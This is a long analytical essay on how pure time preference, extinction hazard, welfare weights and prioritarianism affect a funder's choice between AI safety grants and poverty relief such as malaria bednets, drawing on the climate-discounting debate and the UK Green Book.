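# How discounting and priority to the poor bear on AI safety spending

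## The spending choice and the terms needed to analyse it

AI safety spending pays for work that aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. Poverty relief pays for health programmes and cash transfers for people now living in low-income countries. Both draw on the same limited charitable and public money. A funder choosing between them has to compare a small change in the chance of a future disaster with help that reaches people this year. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to make such comparisons, mostly over climate change.

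A funder with $100 million is choosing between two proposals. One is research and policy work that would slightly lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by advanced AI that kills everyone. The other is health programmes for poor children, such as insecticide-treated bednets in places with malaria. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives, which is $4,000 a life, or 25,000 lives for $100 million. The estimate is some years old and costs may have changed, but it is fairly firm because it rests on programmes that people have run and studied. Nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen, so the safety proposal has no figure of that kind.

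At least one large funder divides its money between these two uses every year. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, including $160 million for a single new research organisation (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It has also set aside $175 million this year for programmes recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

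### What counts as AI safety spending, and how much there is

AI safety spending covers research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), methods for monitoring and restraining systems that might not (control), tests for dangerous abilities, policy work, and training for people who want to join the field. What else counts is a matter of judgement. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, runs an "AI resilience" programme that includes model safety, defence against biological threats, and the effects of AI on young people, some of which a stricter count would exclude.

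The most useful public tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of grantmakers last updated on 1 November. Its rows add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals are rough, partly because some grants from one funder to another are counted in both funders' rows. Several of the 2026 entries are targets, and the $100 million for the Swiss funder Macroscopic seems to cover all its planned giving, including for animal welfare. Commitments can also cover more than one year's spending, such as Coefficient Giving's recent commitment of more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research.

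The larger gap is that the tally omits government budgets and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Outsiders have to estimate the companies' spending from indirect signs. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate from staffing and concluded that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the labs' publications by title. Neither headcounts nor titles convert easily into dollars. The true total is therefore probably above $1.85 billion, but it is hard to say by how much. It is still small compared with investment in AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in generative AI alone at $33.9 billion in 2024.

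The broadest measure of aid is official development assistance, which is what governments give. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts it at $174.3 billion, down 23.1% in real terms in one year, the largest fall on record. That total includes $23 billion spent on refugees inside the donor countries, which is not poverty relief. Health aid is a closer match. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports a preliminary estimate of $39.1 billion for 2025 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. That is nearly 70 times the AI safety grants on Manifund's list for the same year.

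Safety grants look set to triple in 2026, while donor governments' direct health aid is shrinking. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) projects that this aid will fall by 29 to 46% between 2024 and 2026, from $17.6 billion, with malaria among the worst-hit areas. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) forecasts that if aid of all kinds keeps shrinking at its current pace, there could be 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 6.2 to 12.6 million), including 2.5 million among children under five.

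The funder needs to know what the *next* $100 million would achieve, which these totals don't show. The aid cuts have probably raised the value of the next health dollar by leaving good programmes short of money. Fast growth in safety grants may have lowered the value of the next safety dollar, if funders took the best projects first. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that staff may now be scarcer than money.

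### The basic concepts

The *present value* of a later benefit is the amount today that a decision-maker would treat as equally good. With a yearly discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t. At 3.5% a year, $100 in 30 years has a present value of about $36.

One possible reason to discount is *pure time preference*, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. If its yearly rate, δ, is 1%, a year of healthy life 50 years from now counts for about 61% as much as an otherwise identical year today.

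People easily confuse δ with the *extinction hazard* (h), the yearly probability that humanity goes extinct, given that it has survived so far. A benefit due in a century does no good if nobody is alive to receive it. If h is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving that long.

*Diminishing marginal utility* means that an extra dollar benefits a person less the richer they already are. The elasticity of marginal utility (η) measures how fast this benefit falls as consumption rises. To someone who consumes c dollars' worth a year, an extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to 1/c^η. When η is 1, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $10,000. When η is 2, it is worth a hundred times as much.

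This gives a second reason to discount money, quite separate from impatience. If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, people later will be richer, and the value of an extra dollar to them falls by roughly ηg a year. Adding this *growth term* to pure time preference gives the *consumption discount rate*:

r = δ + ηg

HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) gives the British government's values for these terms. The Green Book is the Treasury's guide to judging public projects. The Treasury sets δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, then adds 1% for catastrophic and other large-scale risks, which brings the rate to 3.5% for the first 30 years. More than half of that rate comes from expected growth, and only half a percentage point is pure time preference.

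The growth term applies only to benefits measured in money. An analyst who discounts a future child's health at the full 3.5% in effect treats that health as less important because the child will have more to spend.

The same η applies to comparisons between people alive at the same time. A *welfare weight* is a multiplier on money gains that reflects how much more an extra dollar does for a poorer person. If η is 1 and the reference person has an income of $50,000 a year, a $10 gain to someone with $500 a year counts as $1,000. A funder who picks a high η therefore gives more weight to gains for today's poor and less to money that will go to richer people later.

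Welfare weights adjust for how much a given sum of money improves each person's wellbeing, but they count equal gains in wellbeing equally. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain in wellbeing matters more when the person who gets it is worse off. If two children would each gain an equally good year of life, a prioritarian favours the child whose life is going worse. This extra multiplier is called a *priority weight*, and it applies on top of any welfare weight on money.

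To compare safety with other goods, governments also need a price for reductions in risk. The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the money people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If each person in a group would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the VSL is $10 million. US federal regulators generally use this figure, according to Gilson (2026). Poor people have a lower VSL because they have less money to give up, not because their lives are worth less.

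The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Roughly eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, even though it will almost certainly save nobody and has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone.

Counting future people makes expected values enormous. According to Hupfer, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on preventing AI takeover adds a trillion lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 for bednets. Much of the case for *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in present decisions, rests on such estimates. Hupfer objects that funders who always follow them will end up neglecting the people in greatest need now, even if no single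 grant harms anyone.

But the case for safety spending does not depend on the trillion. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending against catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI while placing no value on future generations. Both arguments compare safety work with what a society would otherwise do with its money, which is a much easier comparison than the one facing a funder who would otherwise buy bednets.

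### Why climate economists met these problems first

A country that cuts its emissions pays now, but most of the benefit goes to people who will live decades or centuries later and may be much richer than those who paid. The worst harm from climate change falls on the poor. An economist recommending how much a country should spend on cutting emissions therefore has to take a position on pure time preference, economic growth and how much weight to give a poor person's losses.

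Over such long periods, the discount rate can matter more than everything else in the calculation. Preventing $1 million of damage a hundred years from now is worth about $370,000 today at a rate of 1%, and about $20,000 at 4%. Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, the economists in the best-known dispute about this, gave very different advice on how fast to cut emissions, largely because they used different discount rates.

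### How AI risk differs from climate risk

The tools also apply to AI, but the problem differs in when the harm would occur, what would remain afterwards, and the evidence about how likely it is.

Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, could arrive within the next few years, though its own AI lead is uncertain about such forecasts. An AI catastrophe might therefore come within years, although transformative AI could also arrive without one. If the danger is that close, the choice of discount rate hardly matters for people alive today. Preventing $1 million of damage five years away is worth about $951,000 at a 1% rate and $822,000 at 4%, and most other uncertainties in the problem would be much larger than that gap. The rate still matters a great deal for the generations who would have come after them.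 Short timelines also affect when to give. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more to safety organisations than money in two years, since they need time to hire and plan.

The harm may also leave no survivors. Most climate damage makes people poorer or sicker, and the growth term helps to value such losses because there are still people whose incomes economists can compare. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no incomes to compare. The loss would be the rest of the lives of everyone then living and, if they count, all the lives that would have followed. Climate change harms the poor most, whereas such a catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike, so safety work also protects the poor, including the children who would have slept under the bednets.

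Modellers also have to assume the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past ones from which to work out a frequency. Climate scientists, by contrast, have long temperature records and well-tested physics, although the worst outcomes remain uncertain for them too. Gan (2026) states the assumed probabilities openly in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models how an AI company divides its computing power. In one version, developing AI at full speed leads to catastrophe with a probability of 75%; in another, 25%. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early on, lowered the probability to 51% in the first version and 14% in the second. The same computing budget therefore reduced the risk by 24 or 11 percentage points, depending on a starting probability that no data can settle. A grant of $100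 million is a far smaller intervention, and its effect on the risk is even harder to estimate.

### The order of decisions

A funder can make the choice in eight steps. The early steps set how much weight to give different benefits, and the later steps apply those weights to the two proposals.

1. Set δ, by deciding whether welfare counts for less merely because it comes later.
2. Treat extinction risk separately, with an estimate of h. This is a forecast, whereas δ is a moral judgement.
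3. Adjust for growth. The funder chooses η, forecasts g, and applies the growth term only to benefits in money.
4. Weight money by income, using the same η, so that a dollar to a poor family counts for what it does there.
5. Decide whether to add priority weights for people whose lives are going badly.
6. Estimate the benefit of safety work, which means asking both how far the money would lower the risk and what that reduction is worth.
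7. Compare the two uses at the margin. The useful number here is the *break-even risk reduction*, the cut in the probability of AI catastrophe at which a sum does as much good as the same sum spent on poverty relief. The funder can then ask whether the safety proposal is likely to beat it.
8. Divide the budget, knowing that thoughtful people will still disagree about δ, η and priority weights after all the arithmetic is done.

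## Choosing a rate of pure time preference

A funder who sets δ at zero gives a death in 2126 the same weight as a death this year. With any positive rate the later death counts for less, and the difference compounds. The number of deaths t years from now that weigh the same as one death today is (1 + δ)^t:

| δ per year | Deaths in 100 years | Deaths in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
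| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 |
| 3% | 19 | 2.6 million |

At a rate of 3%, a policy that saved one person today and killed two million people in the 2520s would count as an improvement. Few people would accept that, but economists have defended rates close to 3%, usually with much shorter periods in mind.

### The case for zero

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey calculated how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments full weight because he thought discounting them was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination.

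In *Energy policy and the further future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1983) argued that analysts should drop the discount rate and directly count the things that matter. Far-off effects are often less certain, for example, and the people affected may be richer, but these differences match distance in time only roughly. A date gives no more reason to discount suffering than a place does. Someone who pays for bednets presumably doesn't think that a malaria death matters less because it happens 6,000 kilometres away, and it is hard to see why 60 years should be different.

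Tyler Cowen, an economist who wrote against discounting with Parfit, added an argument based on the principle, which most economists accept, that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose a woman could live either in this century or a hundred years later, that her life would go slightly better if she lived later, and that nobody else would be affected. The principle implies that the later life is the better outcome. But with δ at 1%, the later life would have to contain 2.7 times as much welfare to count equally.

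Pure time preference also causes problems when people look back. If δ applied to the past, then at 1% one plague death in 1350 would outweigh more than 800 deaths today. If δ applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their choices, as the philosopher John Broome has pointed out. Suppose a foundation that uses 3% saves one person now instead of 15 people in 2126. Its current trustees can predict that their successors in 2126, who see no reason to give past people extra weight, will think the choice was wrong.

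Even someone who rejects a rate of zero has a reason to move towards it for the far future. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the British Treasury, describes a result by the economist Antony Millner. He considered planners who each favour some δ but admit they may change their minds. If zero is the lowest rate they might come to accept, the rate they all apply to the very distant future tends to zero. The result doesn't settle which rate to use for the next few decades.

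### What market returns show

Kenneth Arrow's *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) distinguished an ethical approach to discounting from a descriptive one. On the ethical approach, the decision-maker judges directly how much later welfare should count. On the descriptive approach, public investment should earn the same return as the private investment it displaces. An analyst who observes a market return r and has values for η and g can then calculate pure time preference as δ = r − ηg.

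William Nordhaus used this reasoning against Nicholas Stern. Stern set δ at 0.1%, solely to account for the risk of extinction. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%, whereas Nordhaus cited returns on investment of around 6%. Even if the true return were 4%, Stern's values for η and growth would imply a δ of 2.7%. Nordhaus denied that this method involved any view on whether the existing distribution of income was fair. He compared it to a marine biologist studying what sea creatures eat without judging their habits. The 2023 version of his climate model, DICE, sets δ at 1% and η at 1.5.

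Part of the argument is sound. A funder who invested $100 million at a real return of 5% would have about $163 million to give away in ten years, and should take that into account. But the return affects how much the money could buy later, not how much a life counts in ten years' time.

This method measures δ unreliably. In 1972 the US government required public investment to earn 10%, based on a study of corporate returns, and in 1992 it lowered this to 7%. Arrow thought such rates could not be defended even on descriptive grounds. He pointed out that short-term Treasury bills, which carry almost no risk, returned about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. If η is 1 and growth is 2%, these three returns give a δ of 8%, 5% and −1%. Freeman and Groom note that any mistake about growth, risk or taxes also causes an error in the estimate of δ.

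The main objection to using market rates is that people who have not been born cannot buy or sell anything, and better data would not change that. Market rates reflect the choices of living people, who are mostly planning for themselves and their families. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, add that capital markets have too many failures for their prices to guide ethical decisions.

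The living may also care about the future more than their savings suggest. A parent who saves for her own children benefits strangers who care about the next generation, but she has no reason to save more for the strangers' sake. Freeman and Groom report a numerical example by the economist Frikk Nesje in which concern for other families' descendants adds 10 to 20% to the altruism inferred from saving. This lowers the efficient discount rate by about 20 to 40%. Freeman and Groom use market returns only as a check on a δ chosen for other reasons, which seems about right.

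### The saving that a zero rate requires

Arrow took the ethical approach seriously but still rejected a zero rate because of what the present generation would have to give up. He took the core of the argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. It concerns a world that lasts forever, in which the first generation can give up some consumption to provide a small gain to every later generation. The first generation's loss is finite, but the undiscounted sum of the later gains is infinite. So however much the first generation has already given up, giving up more would be better still.

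The example is artificial, so Arrow turned to a standard model in which every generation can invest. Suppose capital earns a return α and is the only source of growth. With δ at zero, consumption in the best plan grows at the rate g that makes the growth term, ηg, equal to α. A nation that saves a share s of its income grows at g = sα, so the optimal share is s = 1/η. Arrow cited estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which would mean saving at least two-thirds of income. As η falls towards 1, the Treasury's value, the share approaches 100%.

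In Ramsey's illustration, which assumes no pure time preference, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. He admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concluded that the rate of pure time preference, δ, must be positive and, "very tentatively", proposed 1%.

A δ of 1% only modestly reduces the saving the model requires. With δ included, the best saving rate is s = (α − δ)/(ηα). If the return on capital, α, is 5% and η is 1.5, raising δ from zero to 1% lowers the rate from 67% to 53%. Lowering it to 25% would take a δ of about 3.1%, and a death a century from now would then count for less than a twentieth of a death today. Someone who finds these saving rates intolerable would do better to question the rest of the model. A higher η lowers the required saving, and so does technical progress that makes later people richer without any sacrifice now.

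Cowen and Parfit gave a more basic reply. Someone can believe that later welfare matters as much as present welfare without believing that people must maximise the total whatever the sacrifice to themselves. Most people think a family may spend much of its income on itself, and they don't justify this by saying that strangers suffer less. The philosopher Paul Kelleher has proposed putting this into practice by keeping δ at zero in the calculation and checking separately whether the result puts an unfair burden on people now. Freeman and Groom worry that a government might not carry out the separate check reliably, in which case a small positive δ could serve as a rough safeguard.

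Humanity's future is presumably not infinite. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that undiscounted totals are coherent if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are limits to how good or bad a life can be. The economist Partha Dasgupta has observed that even if the mathematics did require a positive δ, an absurdly small one would be enough.

The saving argument applies only loosely to a funder with $100 million to give away, because the funder's choice hardly affects how much a nation saves. Still, if the money goes to safety work, a family alive today goes without a bednet. One respondent to a survey of experts, quoted by Freeman and Groom, complained that a zero rate in effect ignores the present generation "even if it is the worst-off". This worry is serious, but it is about poverty, so a funder can address it by giving more weight to badly off people whenever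 they live. A positive δ would instead give less weight to everyone in the future, including the poor of 2100.

### Citizens' own preferences

A government might adopt a positive δ because its citizens have one. The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its current citizens. Arthur Pigou, writing a generation earlier, thought the state was also a trustee for people not yet born.

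The choice of rate depends heavily on which preferences count. People's impatience about their own future is a poor guide to how they should treat other people's. Ramsey seems to have distinguished between the two. In a talk to friends, which Arrow quotes, he said that the eventual cooling of the world had almost no present value at compound interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal rate in the talk and the public rate in his 1928 paper.

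People also discount their own later years because they may not live to enjoy them, but this reason does not apply to a society. Freeman and Groom imagine two countries with the same population and the same wellbeing every year. Everyone dies at 65 in the first country and at 70 in the second, and a newborn replaces each person who dies. A planner who discounted for individual mortality would value the first country's future less, even though life there is just as good.

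People's answers about the value of lives in different generations vary with the question. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) reviews a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that both sides have cited. Of Frederick's respondents, 64% said that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. Yet when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a δ of about 1.2%. And 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, a choice that makes sense only with a δ above about 0.8%.

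Other studies in which people choose on behalf of society mostly find rates of about 1% or lower, according to Freeman and Groom, but one from 2026 found about 4%. A government that wanted to use the rate its citizens favor would have trouble finding out what it is. The argument for following citizens' views hardly applies to a private foundation, which has no electorate.

### Stronger duties to people near in time

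Harry Lloyd gives the most direct defence of caring about when harms and benefits occur. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in 70 years. She can stop only one. Many of the people he has asked say she should save the smaller town. At a constant rate, that choice requires a δ of at least 0.26% a year.

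Lloyd's view concerns duties, so he can agree that the later deaths would be just as bad. He holds that the duty to prevent them is weaker, in the way that many people think they owe more to friends than to strangers. In his view, time creates a similar tie because people who are close in time share more of the events they can still affect. The woman in the bunker today and the residents of the first town in five days' time have almost the same future, and so almost the same things to worry about. By the time the second missile lands, 70 years of those events will be over. In answer to the comparison between dates and places, he says that distance in space makes no such difference, because people who need saving at the same moment share equally in her future wherever they are.

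Lloyd does not want the duty to fade away completely. At a constant 1%, one death today would outweigh a billion deaths about 2,100 years from now, which he finds as implausible as his opponents do. He therefore has the duty weaken with time until it reaches a floor, which represents what everyone owes to anyone. He accepts that, as a result, a person's priorities can change as events come closer, even if she has learned nothing new. He compares this to a man who knows that he will be widowed and remarry, and whose strongest duties will then pass from his first wife's projects to his second wife's.

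Lloyd applies this to a choice much like the funder's. Using one of the more optimistic estimates for work against engineered pandemics, he calculates that $3,500 could either save one life through malaria nets or add 500 lives in expectation, nearly all of them in the distant future. If the floor is somewhat below 1/500, which he thinks is reasonably plausible, the donor should buy nets.

That conclusion depends heavily on where he puts the floor, which he can set only by intuition. With the trillion lives that Greaves and MacAskill estimate for AI, the floor would have to be below one in 40 trillion, which is hardly different from letting the duty fade away. He also admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap between two people's futures.

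Lloyd's explanation also fits bednets badly. He makes clear that it covers only people who can have moral duties themselves, and many of the people nets save are infants. By that reasoning, being alive now doesn't give a baby with malaria a stronger claim to help.

In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen defends the related view that people alive today owe more to their closer descendants than to remote ones. One objection he considers, from Parfit, is that special ties might justify helping one's own first but give no reason to discount grave harms. This objection matters more for a company that builds dangerous AI than for a charity choosing between bed nets and safety research. The charity is deciding whom to help, but the company would be imposing a risk on later people, and special concern for the present generation is a much weaker excuse for that.

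### What experts choose

Freeman and Groom bring together the main surveys. In the best known, a 2018 survey by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, economists' answers for δ had a mean of 1.1% and a median of 0.5%. The most common answer was zero, and 38% of answers lay between zero and 0.1%.

In 2023 Nesje and colleagues compared economists with philosophers. The economists again had a mean of 1.1% and a median of 0.5%, while the philosophers had a mean of 0.9% and a median of zero. If none of the philosophers chose a negative rate, at least half chose exactly zero and the rest averaged at least 1.8%. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Lloyd quotes, has called his profession "nearly unanimous" in rejecting a positive rate, but a sizeable minority in the survey disagreed. When the philosophers chose δ and η as a pair for Nordhaus's climate model, the median pair was δ = 0.075% and η = 1.25.

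Freeman and Groom ran their own survey for the British review. The median δ was 0.5% for the whole sample, for government respondents and for UK academics, but only 0.1% in the subgroup they class as experts. They recommend keeping δ at 0.5%. They see equal treatment as the most direct ethical argument and accept that it favours zero. Their arguments against zero are the claims of the present generation, the burden that a zero rate can place on it, and the difficulty of ranking endless futures.

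They also have a practical worry about setting δ to zero. If nothing else changed, a planner would be indifferent between a hospital today and the same hospital in 1,000 years, which they find absurd. With δ at 0.5%, one hospital now is worth about two in 140 years. Even so, they call a positive δ a blunt solution.

The agreement on 0.5% is weaker evidence than it looks. At least one respondent to the British survey defended 0.5% because it was the median in Drupp's survey. The figure was also already official policy, and people often stay close to a number they have been given. Still, 0.5% is a defensible compromise for roads and hospitals. Freeman and Groom advise against keeping zero as an alternative in sensitivity tests, because they think other parts of the discount rate handle long-run concerns better. That advice suits projects that leave the number of future people unchanged, but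 not decisions that affect whether future people will exist at all.

### What δ changes for AI safety

Suppose an AI catastrophe would happen in ten years. A δ of 1% reduces the weight on each life lost then by about 9.5%, since 1/1.01^10 is about 0.905. A δ of 0.5% reduces it by about 5%, and a δ of 3% by about 26%.

Even this overstates the effect on the comparison with poverty relief. People who die lose mostly their later years, and a funder who counts years of life has to discount those years in both cases. If a bednet saves a child now who lives another 60 years, those years count on average for about 75% of their full value at a 1% rate. Someone who dies in the catastrophe, and would otherwise have lived 40 more years, loses years that count on average for about 74%. The two reductions nearly cancel, so for people now alive, the choice between zero and 1% hardly affects the comparison.

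When an estimate includes later generations, its result can depend almost entirely on the rate of pure time preference, δ. If population and wellbeing stayed constant forever, the whole discounted future would be worth 1/δ years at today's level, or 1,000 years at 0.1%, 200 at 0.5%, 100 at 1% and 33 at 3%. At zero, every future year counts in full, so if humanity survived for another million years, the total would be 10,000 times as large as at 1%. Longtermist estimates therefore depend on a δ of zero or extremely close to it, and separately on humanity's chances of lasting that long.

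Some cases for action hold whatever δ one chooses. Chichilnisky and colleagues note that by 2007 Arrow thought this was true of limiting carbon dioxide, and Jones's result suggests that it may be true of AI safety too. A funder who counts only people now alive can simply use 0.5%. One who also counts later generations should try both zero and 1% to see whether the decision changes.

People often make the mistake of raising δ because they doubt the forecast. One of Freeman and Groom's respondents suggested that global uncertainty might "edge pure time preference up a bit", but thought the rate should probably be left alone. Parfit advised adjusting for how likely an event is, not when it happens.

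Using δ to express doubt about a forecast gives strange results. Suppose a sceptical funder sets it at 5%. A catastrophe forecast for ten years from now then loses 39% of its weight, but one forecast for two years from now loses only 9%, although the earlier forecast is bolder. The same 5% also reduces the value of the later years of the child saved from malaria to less than a third, although the funder had no doubts about those years. If the forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the funder believes it is 2%, the calculation should instead use 2%, with δ unchanged. Safety work that removes a given fraction of the risk is then worth a fifth as much.

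## Allowing for the chance of extinction

A funder who sets δ at zero may still give less weight to the far future, because humanity may die out before then. If there is a 10% chance that this happens by 2126, a programme that would help a million people in that year helps 900,000 in expectation.

### Turning a survival chance into a discount rate

Suppose the extinction hazard, h, is the same every year and nothing anyone does can change it. Over a short period dt, humanity's chance of still being around shrinks by the fraction h × dt. Compounded over t years, this gives the chance of surviving that long:

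S(t) = exp(−ht)

The expected welfare of year t is the welfare people would have if they existed, multiplied by S(t). A discount rate of h shrinks it by the same factor, so an analyst can add h to δ and then treat survival as certain. The formula also works in reverse. If S(T) is the chance of surviving T years, then

h = −ln S(T)/T

An even chance of surviving the next century gives h = 0.693/100, or about 0.7% a year.

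| Hazard per year | Extinct within 100 years | Extinct within 1,000 years | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 1,000 years |
| 0.7% | 50% | 99.9% | 143 years |
| 1% | 63% | 99.995% | 100 years |

Raising this part of the rate from 0.1% to 1% a year implies that humanity will probably not survive the next century, when at the lower rate it probably would. For comparison, Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is about 0.18% a year.

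### Where 0.1% and 1% came from

Stern's 0.1% was a judgement about extinction based on little data. One respondent to the survey by Freeman and Groom said it seemed "sort of pulled out of thin air".

The Treasury introduced the 1% in British guidance in 2003 and cited four sources for it. Three estimated an individual's risk of dying, and one of these used the average yearly death rate, which was 1.18% in 1975. Only the fourth, by the economist David Newbery, concerned human extinction. The two kinds of estimate happened to be close, but births make up for individual deaths, so the death rate doesn't measure the risk of extinction.

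The Treasury has since changed its description of the term several times but kept it at 1%. In 2003 the term covered obsolete technology, natural disasters and major wars. The 2026 Green Book drops obsolescence and includes a small premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with national income. The 1% makes up two-thirds of the Treasury's 1.5% discount rate for health.

Freeman and Groom recommend leaving extinction out of the discount rate. They think that nobody knows how large the risk is, and that the exponential formula works only if the risk is constant and policy cannot affect it. Most catastrophes would also leave survivors, and help is worth more to them if they have become poorer, which can lower the discount rate. Freeman and Groom derive the 0.7% figure from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation even odds of getting through this century "without a serious setback",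 and many serious setbacks would fall well short of extinction.

They would accept, in principle, a separate survival adjustment for a small hazard that policy cannot change. If policy can change the hazard, they say analysts should model it directly.

### Risks that the money is meant to change

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, explains why this condition matters. He allows a decision-maker to discount for a possible event if her choice affects neither how likely the event is nor how good or bad everything after it would be. The value of each option is a sum of outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The terms for such an event are identical in both options' sums, so they cancel when the options are compared. That leaves only the outcomes in which the options differ, weighted by the chance that the event has not happened first.

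An advantage of the shortcut is that the analyst never has to say how bad extinction would be. Broome would rather list every outcome with its probability. Mintz-Woo agrees that a complete list would be ideal but thinks it is rarely practical.

An AI catastrophe meets both conditions closely enough for a bednet programme, but it fails the first for an AI safety grant, because the grant's purpose is to make the catastrophe less likely. The extinction terms then no longer cancel, and the funder is paying for the difference between them.

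Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe ten years from now, and a separate extinction risk of 0.1% a year that nobody can change. If δ is zero and world welfare stays constant, the years after the AI danger are worth about 990 years of today's world welfare, provided humanity survives it. A programme that lowers the 10% to 9% is therefore worth about 9.9 years of today's world welfare.

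An analyst who puts the AI risk in the discount rate gets a very different answer. A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years converts to a hazard of 1.05% a year. If she adds that to the rate as a constant, the catastrophe is equally likely with and without the programme, so the programme appears to be worth nothing. She might correct this by crediting the programme with its one-percentage-point reduction in risk, but keep the combined rate of 1.15%. Her answer would then be about 0.8 years, because she is treating a one-time danger as if it recurred every year forever.

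The same 10% does belong in the bednet calculation. A child saved from malaria this year who would otherwise live another 60 years has a 10% chance of losing the last 50, so the net gives her 55 years in expectation.

### Whether a greater danger weakens the case for prevention

Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that the more seriously people take the risk of extinction, the less reason they have to invest in preventing it. In their model, everyone faces a constant risk of extinction and a separate, constant risk of their own death. A selfish person discounts for both. Someone who cares equally about her descendants can ignore her own death risk if births balance deaths, since a child will take her place, but she still discounts for extinction because it would kill her descendants too. In the long run, a social planner looking after a population of constant size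 also discounts at the extinction risk alone.

Bad news about extinction therefore makes people more impatient. Growiec and Prettner infer that people will also spend less on prevention, which makes extinction even more likely. They suggest that this helps explain why governments neglect such risks.

The inference goes beyond what the model supports, because the model treats extinction risk as a fixed number that nobody can pay to reduce. The model is good evidence that a society expecting to die out would build fewer railways, but not that it should spend less on preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular intervention would lower the risk, as a planner considering AI safety grants normally would.

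How a higher risk changes such a planner's incentive to reduce it depends on whether the danger recurs. If the hazard is 0.1% every year, the expected future is 1,000 years long, and removing a tenth of this year's risk is worth 0.01% of that, or a tenth of a year. If the hazard is 1% every year, the expected future is only 100 years long, but a tenth of this year's risk is 0.1%, so the gain is again a tenth of a year. If the danger comes only once, the future after it keeps its value, so removing a tenth of a risk that is ten times as high is worth ten times as much.

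In some cases, a higher risk of extinction does make safety work less valuable to a planner. If the risk is 1% a year, safety work that takes 20 years to pay off has an 18% chance of coming too late. And if a grant cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, whatever the starting level, each point protects a shorter future when the recurring risk is higher.

### The value of making one century safer

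The philosopher David Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to whole centuries in *High risk, low reward*. He had earlier extended the model from work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as he explains in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

Let each century of human life have the value v, and let humanity face the same risk r of extinction in every century. If it survives this one, it gains v now, (1 − r)v in expectation from the next century, (1 − r)²v from the one after, and so on. That series adds up to v/r. Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of survival by fr. The value of the programme is therefore

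fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely is worth only one century. If the programme instead removes a fixed amount of risk, it is worth less the higher r is. Cutting 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when r is 0.2%, and a two-hundredth of a century when r is 20%.

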